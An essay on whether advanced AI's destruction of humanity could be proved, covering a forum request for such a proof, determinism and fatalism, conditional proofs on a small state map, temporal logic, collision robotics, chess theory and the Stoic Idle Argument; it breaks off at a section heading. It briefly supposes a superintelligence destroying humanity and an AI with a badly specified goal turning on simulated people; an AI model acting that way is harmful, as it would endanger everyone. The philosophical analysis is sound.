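# Proofs of AI Doom, Determinism and Real Alternatives

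## The dispute over a proof of doom

A proof of AI doom would establish that advanced artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Writers who fear this outcome mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. They mostly argue that doom is probable, or probable enough to worry about, whereas a proof would show that it will happen. No such proof has won general acceptance, and it is hard to say what one would look like, because doom depends partly on what people do and people can respond to arguments. The subject therefore draws on two older fields. Philosophers of free will ask whether people can ever act otherwise than they do, and decision theorists ask how to compare several actions when only one of them will ever happen.

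### A request for a proof

In 2022 an essayist on an internet forum asked for a proof of doom. He expected people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to reason across the whole range of subjects that humans can) within about twenty years. He also expected it to kill everyone at once and then spread outward at the speed of light, destroying whatever it reached. He complained that he could not convince even friends who trusted him on most technical matters. His argument required several intuitive leaps, and each listener balked at one of them and then rejected the rest. He thought some of the people who could cause the disaster did not know they could.

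The essayist's model of success came from number theory. By Fermat's Christmas theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For example, 13 is 4 plus 9, but 7 is not the sum of two squares. He had always found the result tedious. He reckoned that he could have followed a famous one-sentence proof of it with a lot of effort, but that he would never have tried. Then a friend in a pub showed him a couple of "windmill" pictures that illustrate the proof's central idea. After playing with them for a few days, he believed the theorem and thought he could explain it to a curious ten-year-old in an hour.

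He therefore defined a proof as an argument strong enough to convince a listener. He wanted a proof of doom that would convince anyone clever enough to build dangerous AI. A version in symbols that a computer could check would be welcome but not required.

Mathematicians use the word "proof" more narrowly. A deductive proof is a chain of steps from stated premises to a conclusion that cannot be false if the premises are true. If the last train has gone, and the train is your only way home tonight, you are not getting home tonight, whether or not you accept it. A persuasive proof is an argument or a piece of evidence that convinces its audience. A photograph of a dented door may be enough proof for an insurer, even if the owner dented the door himself. The windmill pictures are part of an argument that is both deductive and persuasive, which is perhaps why the essayist saw no need to choose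 between the two meanings.

When one reader objected in the comments that any real proof would come too late to be useful, he clarified that he was not after a watertight formal proof and would be a little surprised if humanity were doomed "to mathematical standards". He wanted something viral, the sort of thing a marketing AI might invent if it could tell only the truth. Without that condition, a good enough lie would meet his definition. He had also conceded in the essay that he might be wrong, and that trying to prove an idea is often a good way to find out that it is false. That benefit comes from deduction, and making an argument go viral would reveal very little about whether it is true.

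Other readers suggested alternatives to a proof. One thought the future was too complex for a proof, with too many plausible courses in which doom does not occur. This reader advised him to argue instead for a high probability of doom, and said 70 to 90 percent would be enough to make the matter urgent. Another proposed an experiment in which an AI with a badly specified goal is put into a simplified game with simulated people and allowed to extend its abilities, to see whether it turns on them. This second reader granted that the result would prove nothing about the real world, but thought it would make a frightening headline.

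Deduction can persuade, given premises that people accept. Another forum post, *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky*, whose title refers to the prominent AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the comparison with Kurt Gödel. Mathematicians had hoped to found their whole subject on a single consistent set of axioms, but gave up that hope after Gödel showed that no such set could yield every truth. The post lists the assumptions that a case for doom seems to need and finds most of them unproven and heavily debated. Its writer reasons that if anyone had a strong enough argument for each, most intelligent researchers would already agree, and they do not. This is a fair observation about the debate but weak evidence against doom, since plenty of true claims about the future have no proof.

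Even a deductive proof leaves some room for doubt. Noosphere89, in *Noosphere89's Shortform*, describes logic as the special case of probability theory in which 0 and 1 are the only values allowed. A reply on the same page points out that a person's credence, or degree of belief, in a proof can easily be a fraction, although in mathematics it is usually close to 0 or 1. The two remarks are compatible because a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't, while a reader who has checked the steps once may be 95 percent sure that it follows.

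### The objection from determinism

Late in the thread, a sceptic raised a different difficulty, asking whether a proof of doom wouldn't require a deterministic universe, or a "low-level probabilistic" one, where people can watch events but not change them. The sceptic compared this to being inside an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole within which nothing, not even light, can escape.

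The question rests on the reasoning that if somebody proves doom will happen, then it will happen, and if it will happen, nobody can prevent it. On this reasoning, people could be that helpless only if physics alone settled what happens, by strict law or by chance, and they had no influence on it.

One reader answered that a proof conditional on people "not taking any significantly different actions" would be enough. An actuary can prove that a pension fund will run out of money if contributions and payments stay the same, and nobody would conclude from this that the trustees are powerless. The essayist himself answered with two examples. A man falling from an aeroplane into a field of whirling, poisoned blades is doomed, though he can do many things on the way down. A man playing chess against Death is also doomed, though he has the same moves available as his opponent. The two answers differ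 more than they seem to, because the falling man, unlike the pension trustees, has no way out.

The sceptic's phrase "low-level probabilistic" refers to chance in the basic physics of particles, not to the probability of doom. People sometimes confuse the two by describing the dispute as one about a "low-probability universe". Doom might be nearly certain in a universe full of low-level chance, and a deterministic universe might rule it out.

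*[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about chance outcomes once the facts are settled. In its example, a forecaster puts 5 percent on one model of the world, 70 percent on a second and 25 percent on a third. Her P(doom), the overall probability she gives to doom, is 5.7 percent. Most of that comes from the model she thinks least likely, so doom must be more likely than not under that model. In a deterministic universe nothing would be left to chance, but she could still sensibly say 5.7 percent because she would not know which facts held. Her figure therefore reflects what she knows and does not show whether the basic physics contains chance.

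*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a probability of AI doom differs in structure from an engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will fall, though people write both as percentages. Engineers can base their estimate on many bridges, whereas there is no record of past AI dooms to count.

### Determinism, chance and choice

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Nautilus' *The Rise of the Uncertain* describes it as the first moment of a history deciding all the others. For example, someone who knew exactly how a row of dominoes stood and how dominoes topple could say before the first push which would fall.

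Low-level chance is uncontrolled randomness in basic physics. One example is the decay of americium, a radioactive metal used in many household smoke alarms. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determines when a given atom of it will decay. A coin toss is a poor example, since the result depends on the push, the spin and the air, and looks random mainly because nobody measures them.

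Writing in Scientific American, Musser (2015) frames the choice as one between a clockwork and a craps table, then cites philosophers who think the choice is misleading. One of them, Christian List of the London School of Economics, told the magazine that the distinction is "level-specific". Determinism at one level, such as that of atoms, is compatible with indeterminism at another, such as that of minds or communities, and vice versa. On this view, atoms in the brain could follow strict laws while the person kept her freedom of action. If List is right, the words "low-level" in the sceptic's question matter, because the sceptic needed a further argument to get from particles that obey strict laws to people who can only watch, and did not give one.

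Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. A student who thinks she will fail tomorrow's exam whether or not she revises is a fatalist about the exam. A determinist can hold instead that the past already settles that she will revise tonight, and that she will pass because she revises. One reader in the thread came close to fatalism when he asked why opinions about AGI should matter, given that opinions cannot influence a reality outside human control. But people build AGI, and their opinions have some influence on whether they do.

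An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its aims and information, such as a shopper comparing prices or a chess program searching for a move. An option is an action that an agent can take in the sense that matters for deciding. If a diner has money and a menu, the soup and the fish are both options. A real alternative must also be possible given the whole past and the laws of nature. Suppose the diner orders soup. The fish was a real alternative only if the laws and the entire past, including her tastes and appetite, left it possible for her to order fish. If determinism is true, the fish was still an option but not a real alternative.

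Someone replying to Shmi in *All of Shmi's Comments + Replies* describes an agent made of computer code that is trying to decide whether to turn left or right. Physics determines that it will turn left, so turning right was never a real alternative, yet the agent had to treat both turns as options in order to decide. Shmi thinks that the algorithm in a person's brain produces a sensation of free will, and that there are no objective decisions, only the perception of them. Asked about a student facing a test, Shmi would calculate which kind of student passes and not talk about her deciding to study. Shmi calls a position of this sort standard compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true. Many compatibilists would object to that label because they think the student's decision is real.

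### Three questions in one

The sceptic here conflates three questions: whether the future is fixed, whether anyone's choice affects it, and whether anyone could prove what will happen.

A "fixed" future can mean two things. Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature settle the future. A weaker claim is that there is some fact about what will happen, whatever brings it about. *The nature of stochastic events in a block universe* treats the whole of time as a single block and considers how chance would look to a god who saw it from outside. Every instance of a cause in the block would be accompanied by its effect if the cause strictly determines it, but only some would be if the cause works by chance. The god would see one complete history in either case, so the future can be fixed in the weaker sense even if the past does not settle it.

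Neither sense implies that anyone's choice is without effect. In the block universe, the student's revising comes between her enrolment and her pass, and helps produce the pass. The event horizon instead illustrates fatalism about one outcome. A traveller who has crossed one will end up at the centre whichever way she fires her engines, because no option leads out from where she is. Quantum randomness in her engines or her decisions would not help her. The sceptic was right, however, that low-level chance would not by itself give anybody control. Nautilus says that chance takes away both control and foresight.

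Determinism does not mean that anyone living in the world can prove what will happen. Weather forecasters use deterministic equations, but their forecasts still fail after a couple of weeks because small errors in the starting measurements grow. To derive doom from physics, a person would need the laws, an enormously detailed description of the present state of the world, and the means to calculate with them. Some outcomes can be proved without assuming determinism. For example, it can be proved that a careful player never loses at noughts and crosses. The proof covers every reply the opponent could make, so it holds even if the opponent uses radioactive decay to choose squares at random.

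In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson discusses "Knightian freedom", a physical unpredictability that goes beyond chance. A throw of the dice has known odds, but a choice made with Knightian freedom would have no odds to know. If human choices had this property, nobody could calculate even the probability that people will stop building dangerous AI. A proof of doom that depended on such a forecast would fail, but one that covered every choice people might make would still hold, because it would not need the forecast.

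## How a conditional proof of doom is built

A conditional proof of doom shows that doom follows if a stated condition holds. The reader who answered the sceptic suggested a proof conditional on people not taking "any significantly different actions". This condition could mean that AI developers stay on exactly their present course, or that they do anything short of a worldwide halt. The essayist's examples are stronger, because the falling man and the man playing chess against Death seem doomed even if they change what they do.

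### Four claims

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may face. "Keep building larger models" is a policy, and so is "keep building until there is a fatal accident, then stop". Let p be a policy that people could adopt, and let r be a way that everything outside their control, including any opponent, might respond. D(p, r) means that doom follows from the present state if people adopt p and the rest of the world responds with r. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "for at least one".

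| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Doom follows if people keep to one policy, p₀, such as their present one | ∀r D(p₀, r) |
| Nearby policies | Doom follows under every policy in N, a set of policies close to the present one | ∀p in N, ∀r D(p, r) |
| Every policy | Doom follows under every available policy | ∀p ∀r D(p, r) |
| Forced doom | An opponent can reply so well that doom follows under every available policy | ∃r ∀p D(p, r) |

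The every-policy claim implies the nearby-policies claim, since the nearby policies are among the available ones. The nearby-policies claim in turn implies the fixed-policy claim, since the present policy counts as close to itself. Neither converse holds. For example, smoking forty cigarettes a day may ruin a man's lungs, and so may smoking thirty-five, but it doesn't follow that his lungs will be ruined if he quits.

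The every-policy claim also implies forced doom, because if doom follows however the opponent plays, it follows when the opponent plays well. But forced doom implies none of the other three, because an opponent who could win may play badly. To get from forced doom to actual doom, a proof needs the further premise that the opponent will find and use the winning replies. With that premise, r is no longer open, and forced doom becomes the every-policy claim for a world that contains this opponent.

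Computer scientists draw the same distinction when they reason about games. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, call an outcome "inevitable" if it happens on all paths from a given state. They call it "enforcible" by a player if that player has a strategy that brings it about whatever the other player does.

The order of the signs in the forced-doom claim matters, because "every policy has a reply that beats it" is weaker than "one way of replying beats every policy". In rock, paper, scissors, every choice loses to another, but no single choice beats all three. In the games that Chatterjee and colleagues study, players take turns and see every move. For these games, a theorem called determinacy shows that if each of your policies can be beaten, your opponent has one way of replying that beats them all. This isn't guaranteed in a conflict where each side hides its moves.

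### A small map of the future

Suppose the world can be in only five states: Now, Race, Pause, Built and Doom. In Race, laboratories compete to build superintelligence, and in Built, one of them has succeeded. The table lists what people can do in each state and where each action leads.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Now | continue or slow | Race |
| Now | stop | Pause |
| Race | continue or slow | Built |
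| Race | stop | Pause |
| Pause | wait | Pause |
| Pause | continue | Race |
| Built | anything | Doom |

This map contains no chance and no opponent, so r has only one value and drops out of the symbols.

A doomed state is a situation from which every available policy leads to doom. The calculation finds these states by starting with Doom and working backwards. It adds any state in which every action leads into the set found so far, and repeats until no more states qualify. Built is added on the first pass, because every action there leads to Doom. Race would be added on the second pass if all its actions led to Built, but stopping leads to Pause. Now and Pause also stay out of the set, because people can stop in Now and wait in Pause. This leaves Built and Doom as the only doomed states.

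Yet "always continue" provably leads from Now to Race, then to Built, then to Doom. Given the map, this proof is as rigorous as any in arithmetic, even though Now is not a doomed state. The nearby-policies claim also holds if "nearby" covers any mixture of continuing and slowing, because slowing leads to the same states, but the every-policy claim is false.

People have three choices in Now, three in Race and two in Pause, which gives 18 policies. This count ignores their choices in Built, which make no difference. Ten of the 18 policies end in Doom. In two of those ten, people stop at first, but then leave Pause, go back to Race and continue to Built. Some of the safe policies are odd. For example, people could stop whenever they are racing and continue whenever they are paused, and so move between Race and Pause for ever. The probability of doom can't be read off as ten out of 18, because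 people don't choose policies at random.

Small changes to the map change the result. If nobody can stop a race once it has begun, every action in Race leads to Built, and Race becomes a doomed state. Now is still not doomed, because people can stop before the race starts. If that option is also removed, Now becomes doomed, and the same calculation proves the every-policy claim. A critic would dispute the map's assumptions about whether people can stop a race, whether a pause can last, and whether every action in Built leads to Doom, which no calculation on the map can settle.

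### On all paths and on some path

Branching-time logic is a notation for trees of possible futures. Computer scientists use it to check, for example, that no run of a program ever divides by zero. A path is one complete course of events through the tree. The operator A means "on all paths", E means "on some path", and F means "eventually". So AF doom means that doom eventually comes on every path, and EF doom means that it eventually comes on at least one.

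EF doom is true in all five states of the map, even in Pause, because people can go back to racing. AF doom is true only in Built and Doom. So in Now, AI could destroy humanity, but it is a mistake to think it will do so whatever people do.

The backward calculation relies on an equivalence that Goranko and Rumberg (2020), in *Supplement to Temporal Logic*, give in a more general form:

AF doom ↔ (doom or AX AF doom)

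X means "at the next step". In words, doom comes on all paths from a state exactly when the state is already Doom, or doom comes on all paths from every possible next state. Each pass of the calculation applies this rule once more.

Fixing a policy removes every branch the policy does not take. "Always continue" leaves only one path from Now, and that path ends in Doom, so doom occurs on every remaining path. A conditional proof is thus an all-paths proof about a smaller tree, and its condition specifies which branches to remove. The branches are options, but the logic does not determine whether physics leaves more than one of them open.

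Neither operator captures forced doom. In a lost chess position, the opponent may still blunder and allow a draw, so the player does not lose on every path. He does lose on some path, but that is true of nearly every position, so he learns very little from it. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* introduced a more general logic, with operators that select only the paths that are possible outcomes of a game. One can then ask whether the opponent has a strategy that makes the player lose on every path consistent with it.

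### The falling man

The man falling towards the poisoned blades can wave his arms, curl up or turn over, but he lands on the blades whatever he does. Roboticists call a situation like his an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable Collision States* defines it as a state from which a system eventually hits an obstacle, no matter which trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how the system moves and for moving obstacles.

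A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400 divided by 10, or 40 metres. If a wall stands 30 metres ahead and the driver has no room to steer round it, she will hit it whatever she does. Half a second earlier she was 40 metres away and could just have stopped, though she may not have noticed anything special about that moment.

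Her choice still affects how hard she hits the wall. Full braking over 30 metres cuts the square of her speed from 400 to 100, so she hits the wall at 10 metres per second. If she doesn't brake, she hits it at 20, with four times the energy. Even a proof of the every-policy claim covers only the outcome it names, so it wouldn't leave people able only to watch, as the sceptic thought. People in a doomed state might still decide when doom came and how they lived until then.

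In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the starker case of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a large wall only 2 metres away. "Clearly the robot is doomed," he writes. The region of inevitable collision grows with the square of the speed, so the driver above would need 160 metres to stop from 40 metres per second. LaValle also points out that a robot with room to swerve can avoid a small obstacle. A proof that considered only braking would be wrong in that case because it omits swerving.

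LaValle's most elaborate example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no action can prevent a crash once the plane is inside, the region includes the whole cave. It also includes every state outside from which the plane cannot avoid flying in, just as Race became a doomed state once it led only to Built. LaValle treats a car in a dead-end alley differently. If the car cannot reverse, it is trapped, but it can avoid a collision by stopping and staying where it is. Similarly, people who could never leave Pause might have lost a great deal, but they would not have been destroyed.

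For most real systems, nobody can work out the region exactly. LaValle says there is no practical way at present to determine accurately whether a state belongs to it. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* says that most approximations roboticists have proposed are either too conservative or fail to guarantee safety. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* found that in a crowd, the set of possible inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot must stop and wait too frequently. The paper estimates the probability of a collision instead.

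A roboticist who is unsure whether a state is doomed can treat it as doomed and keep the robot away from it, though this wastes some time. But a proof of doom fails if it relies on counting a doubtful state as doomed. It needs the opposite kind of approximation, which may miss some doomed states but never includes a safe one.

### Playing chess against Death

The chess player faces an opponent, so the relevant claim is forced doom. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is generally regarded as the first formal theorem about games. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) gives the modern version: in chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The paper extends this result to all two-player games of complete information in which players alternate moves and the game ends after finitely many stages.

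Zermelo wanted to define the value of a position without subjective notions such as the "perfect player". He defined a position as winning for White if there is a set of continuations that all end in a win for White and include an answer to every move Black could make. Whether White can force a win therefore depends on the rules and the position, not on who is playing.

Many textbooks credit Zermelo with a proof that works backwards from the end of the game, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that he did not use one. A closer match to the calculation on the map is a rule that the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár gave some fifteen years later. White's winning positions form the smallest set that meets two conditions:

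- If it is White's turn and at least one move leads into the set, the position belongs to the set.
- If it is Black's turn and every move leads into the set, the position belongs to the set.

The condition for Black's turns is the same one that defined the doomed states, with Black in place of the people. The condition for White's turns is added because Black has an opponent. The definition specifies the "smallest" set because the set of all positions also meets both conditions.

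Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win could take. He argued that White never needs more moves than there are positions. If a position came up twice, White could have played the first time as he did the second, and won sooner. Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might not respond the same way both times. Kalmár answered this objection by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position.

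Doomed states on a finite map have a similar deadline. A path from a doomed state to Doom cannot contain a loop, because people could then avoid Doom by going round the loop for ever. Doom therefore arrives in fewer steps than there are states. For doom to be inevitable even though people could delay it for as many steps as they liked, some state on the map must offer infinitely many options.

Zermelo's theorem doesn't establish which of the three cases is true of chess, as Zermelo himself said about the starting position. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of solution to a game. An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position, a weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this value, and a strong solution gives the best strategy from every legal position. *Learning to Play* (2026)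 lists Nine Men's Morris, Awari and checkers, but not chess, among the games that people have solved. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that chess "will be fully solved one day" (Dornbusch, *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, 2026), and nobody had announced a solution by early December.

The answers are known for positions with few pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, a February 2026 announcement from a free chess website, describes how its developers compute endings backwards from checkmate. They already had complete tables for up to seven pieces and have now added tables for some positions with eight. The new tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover 1.3 percent of the roughly 38 million billion legal eight-piece positions. Complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game begins with 32 pieces. Hamkins (2025), in *The fundamental theorem of finite games*,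 thinks it more likely that neither side can force a win from the start, and notes that about half of top-level championship games end in draws.

A player's loss is forced if no move would save him against correct play, and predictable but not forced if he has saving moves but is unlikely to find them. An amateur who plays a grandmaster will almost certainly lose, but if chess is a draw under perfect play, he has a saving move every turn until he misses one.

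The Lichess tables show that White had a forced win in an ending that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi reached in 1976, but the game ended in a draw. The tables also include a position from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov in which only one move, a bishop move into the corner, held the draw for Black. Nobody established this convincingly for about thirty years. A spectator in 1984 could have checked Black's sensible-looking moves, seen that each one lost, and wrongly concluded that Black was doomed.

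*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) distinguishes the best move from a move that someone has shown to be best. In one example, a player chooses between a safe move and a risky one. The risky move wins against every reply except the last one she would examine, and her clock runs out before she reaches it. The safe move is best, but she has no time to prove it. Likewise, people could be doomed without being able to show it, or have a way out that nobody has found.

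The essayist's example supports only a predictable loss. Nobody has shown that either colour can force a win from the opening position, and if Hamkins is right, neither can. In that case the man loses to Death because he eventually makes a mistake. The essayist also stressed that the man has the same moves available as his opponent, which suggests that they differ in skill. A proof that he will lose would need a premise about how he chooses his moves. The result would be a fixed-policy claim about a man who plays as he does, and probably only a claim about likelihood. The same is true of published arguments for doom that rest on a superintelligence's superior skill.

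One could object that a move the man will never find is not really available to him. If "available" covers only policies he could find and carry out, he may be doomed under every one of them. But this version of the every-policy claim depends on his limits as well as the rules of chess, and it would no longer hold if he took lessons or used a chess program.

### Which actions count as significantly different

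The reader's phrase "significantly different actions" needs a definition, and the most tempting one is useless. Suppose it means actions different enough to avert doom. The proof then shows that doom will come unless people do something that averts it. This is true in every possible world, including one in which AI is harmless. A doctor could be just as sure that any patient will die this year unless he does something that keeps him alive. In the symbols used earlier, N has become the set of policies that end in doom, and of course all of those end in doom. (A conditional can also be true only because its condition is false, which matters for agents reasoning about actions they will not take.)

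Whoever offers the proof must therefore name the excluded actions without referring to their outcomes. One test is whether a person who knew nothing about the consequences could tell which policies the proof covers. "Contributions and payments stay the same", the condition in the pension fund example, passes this test. So does "nobody stops in Now or in Race", and so would "no government halts a training run before 2040". Each of these conditions could turn out to be false, and showing that disaster follows from it takes some knowledge of pensions or AI.

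Calling the excluded actions "large" does not help much, because a small change in what people do can make a large difference to the outcome. Black's saving move in 1984 differed from a losing one only in where he put a bishop. On the map, if people stop in Race and continue everywhere else, they never reach Doom. So the nearby-policies claim is false if N contains every policy that differs from the present one in a single state, although it was true when N contained only mixtures of continuing and slowing.

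Leaving out actions because people rarely take them is also risky. When a chess player's pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player exchanges it for a queen, rook, bishop or knight, nearly always a queen. For one family of endings, the developers at Lichess would need to work out 175 other endings first if they allowed every exchange, but only 8 if they allowed just queens. They rejected this shortcut because it gives the wrong result for some positions. A conditional proof could legitimately use the shortcut, provided that it stated the condition "if players only ever take queens".

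"People acting as they do now" can mean that people repeat their present actions or that they keep to their present policy. If their policy is to continue until a fatal accident and then stop, they would stop after the accident without changing their policy, and a proof that held their actions fixed would no longer apply. Similarly, the trustees of a pension fund may have a rule that raises contributions when the reserves fall below some level. The actuary's proof would still be valid, but its condition would no longer hold once the rule took effect.

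Even a well-stated conditional proof doesn't show that the actions it assumes nobody takes would prevent doom. On the map, doom follows if nobody ever stops, but two of the policies that begin by stopping also end in Doom. One reader in the original thread thought the essayist needed a compelling argument of the form "if you do X, then doom won't obtain", and that this would be much harder to find than a proof of doom.

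## Does determinism make an outcome inevitable?

A conditional proof treats people as having several policies to choose from. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature already settle which one they will follow. A critic could object that the other policies are then not real alternatives, and that if doom is coming, it is inevitable. Greek and Roman philosophers debated a very similar objection.

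### The patient and the doctor

The Stoics, a school that began in Athens around 300 BC, believed that a chain of causes fixes every event. They called this chain fate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, they meant the fate of physics, not of superstition. Their opponents answered with the Idle Argument, also known as the Lazy Argument, which concerns a sick man:

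1. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
2. If he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
3. He is fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in his calling a doctor.

If "humanity survives" replaces the recovery and "people stop building AI" replaces the call to the doctor, the same steps lead to the conclusion that there is no point in stopping AI development.

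Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source for Chrysippus’*, points out that "whether or not" means something different in each of the first two lines. In line 1 it means that the doctor is not needed, and in line 2 that the doctor is not enough. Calling a doctor has a point if the man would recover with one, which line 2 denies, and would not recover without one, which line 1 denies.

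Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, accepted line 3 but denied that lines 1 and 2 hold in general. Some outcomes, he said, are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. Oedipus was fated to be born to Laius, but not regardless of whether Laius slept with a woman. Chrysippus also imagined someone predicting that the boxer Hegesarchus would leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of the prediction, since it was based on how well he guards himself. In the same way, the sick man's call to the doctor and his recovery may be "co-fated". Even if the past settles that he will call and recover, it can still be true that he would die if he didn't call.

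Patients sometimes recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, therefore takes Chrysippus to mean that an outcome is co-fated with all the causes that produce it in a particular case, not only those it always requires.

Chrysippus also allowed for simple outcomes, which happen whatever a person does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. The classicist David Sedley defends the example by supposing that many courses of action would have ended in Socrates' death that day. If he had escaped from prison, for instance, he might have fallen ill and died on the road. Susanne Bobzien, another historian of Stoicism, objects that nobody could then tell which outcomes are simple, so the sick man could stay in bed because his death might be one of them. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom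 and Determinism*, calls the example inapt, since the time of Socrates' death depends on what he does. A better example is that Socrates will die some day.

Doom would be a simple outcome if every policy led to it, and a co-fated one if it happened only because of what people did. Determinism is compatible with both, so we cannot tell from determinism which kind doom would be.

### Where the reply falls short

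Hildebrandt reports that scholars generally find the traditional Idle Argument unconvincing but question how much else Chrysippus' reply achieves. Diogenianus, an ancient critic, thought that what depends on us and what happens by fate are as opposed as sweet and bitter. On his view, if my coat survives because I look after it, and it is in my power either to look after it or to neglect it, then I, not fate, control whether it survives.

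Hildebrandt adds that although Chrysippus shows that actions matter, a lazy man could still say that his laziness was not up to him, any more than stepping into the road is up to someone who was pushed. Chrysippus answered this separately by comparing a man to a cylinder on a slope. A push starts the cylinder rolling, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. Similarly, events outside a man prompt him to act, but his own character determines what he does. Hildebrandt thinks this is a reasonable sense of "up to him", but she notes that other causes formed his character and that philosophers still dispute whether that matters.

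Tad Brennan, another scholar of the Stoics, objects that deliberation is pointless unless the person can choose between at least two options. Whether deliberation requires real alternatives is a separate question. Soto, in *The idle argument and Chrysippus' rebuttal*, holds that Chrysippus' reply doesn't answer the argument's central objection because it doesn't explain what would motivate anyone to act. But the boxer has an obvious motive to keep his guard up, since he will get hit if he doesn't.

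Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote around AD 200, argued that if nobody can tell whether determinism is true, it is safer to reject it. People who wrongly reject it make a mistake only in words, since they do what they were always going to do, while people who wrongly accept it may give up efforts that would have made a difference. Hildebrandt considers this Alexander's best argument against the Stoics, but it only compares the risks of the two mistakes and is no evidence that determinism is false.

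Lines 1 and 2 still fail despite these objections, so Chrysippus' reply succeeds against fatalism. But it doesn't show that the sick man could have acted differently. The Stoics denied that people are free to choose between opposite actions, and thought they could do without this freedom.

### Avoiding harm in the Game of Life

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that determinism does not make everything that happens inevitable, because "inevitable" means "unavoidable" and a deterministic world can contain things that avoid harm.

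His example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway created in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, and one rule fixes its next state:

- If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on.
- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

When three cells in a row are on, with no others on nearby, the middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step, and so on forever.

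A "glider" is a group of five cells that travels across the grid, and an "eater" is a pattern that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Enthusiasts who design such patterns usually think about gliders and eaters rather than single cells. They look for ways to protect a pattern from whatever might hit it, such as adding a part that deflects gliders, even though the starting grid and the rule fix everything that follows.

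Dennett argues that some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms. Whatever they avoid was avoidable, so not everything in those worlds is inevitable. He concludes that determinism does not imply inevitability.

He anticipated the objection that real avoidance would mean changing what was going to happen. He replied that if a baseball is flying at your face and you duck, you have avoided it. In a deterministic world the ball was never going to hit you, but that is because seeing it made you duck.

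### Steward's objection

In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Steward (2006) grants for the sake of argument that patterns in the Game of Life avoid things, but objects that only events that actually happen can be inevitable. If you duck a ball, people who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean that your ducking was inevitable, not the ball hitting your face, which never happened. On this reading, Dennett's conclusion is true, but his opponents never denied it.

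She then repairs the argument by adding the premises that whatever is avoidable could have come about, and that if something else could have come about, what did happen was not inevitable. The argument now concerns actual events, as it should, but it depends on the word "could". Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that there is exactly one physically possible future at any instant. If the ball hitting you was not part of any physically possible future, it is hard to see how it could have happened.

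Dennett answered that "could" has a narrow and a broad sense. In his example, a golfer misses a short putt. In the narrow sense, the golfer could have made it only if the ball goes in in some possible world that has the same laws as ours and matches it exactly just before the stroke. If determinism is true, there is only one such world, and in it the golfer misses. The broad sense also includes worlds with tiny differences, and in some of these the ball goes in. Dennett thought the broad sense was the useful one. For example, someone who says that a ship doing 20 knots can do 25 does not mean that it can do so with every valve exactly as it is now.

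Steward replies that "inevitable" must then have two senses as well. Under determinism, the miss was inevitable in the narrow sense but not in the broad one. The word's origin does not rule out the narrow sense, since people can use it to mean that things were bound to go as they did. She adds that people who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the actual situation, not in a slightly different one. Fischer (2003) made a similar complaint in reviewing Dennett's book. He agreed that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, but he thought it natural to picture one's options as paths leading from the actual past under the actual laws. A benefit on some other path gives a person a reason to act only if they can "get there from here".

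Steward then rejects Dennett's account of "could" entirely. She argues that "the golfer could have holed the putt" means he had an ability that made success likely, which is a claim about the actual world. Nearby worlds show at most what he would or might have done, and asking what he could have done in them raises the same question about "could" again. Without the two senses, she argues, it is a contradiction to say that an avoided harm could have come about in a deterministic world. So either Life patterns don't really avoid anything, or avoidable harms need not have been possible. She regards the choice as largely a matter of terminology.

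She concludes that Dennett's argument fails, but that our ordinary beliefs about what people could have done are true. She infers that determinism conflicts with those beliefs and that we would need a very good reason to think determinism might be true. A compatibilist could accept much of her account of ability but reject this inference, because a golfer in a deterministic world might have the same skill.

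### The Consequence Argument

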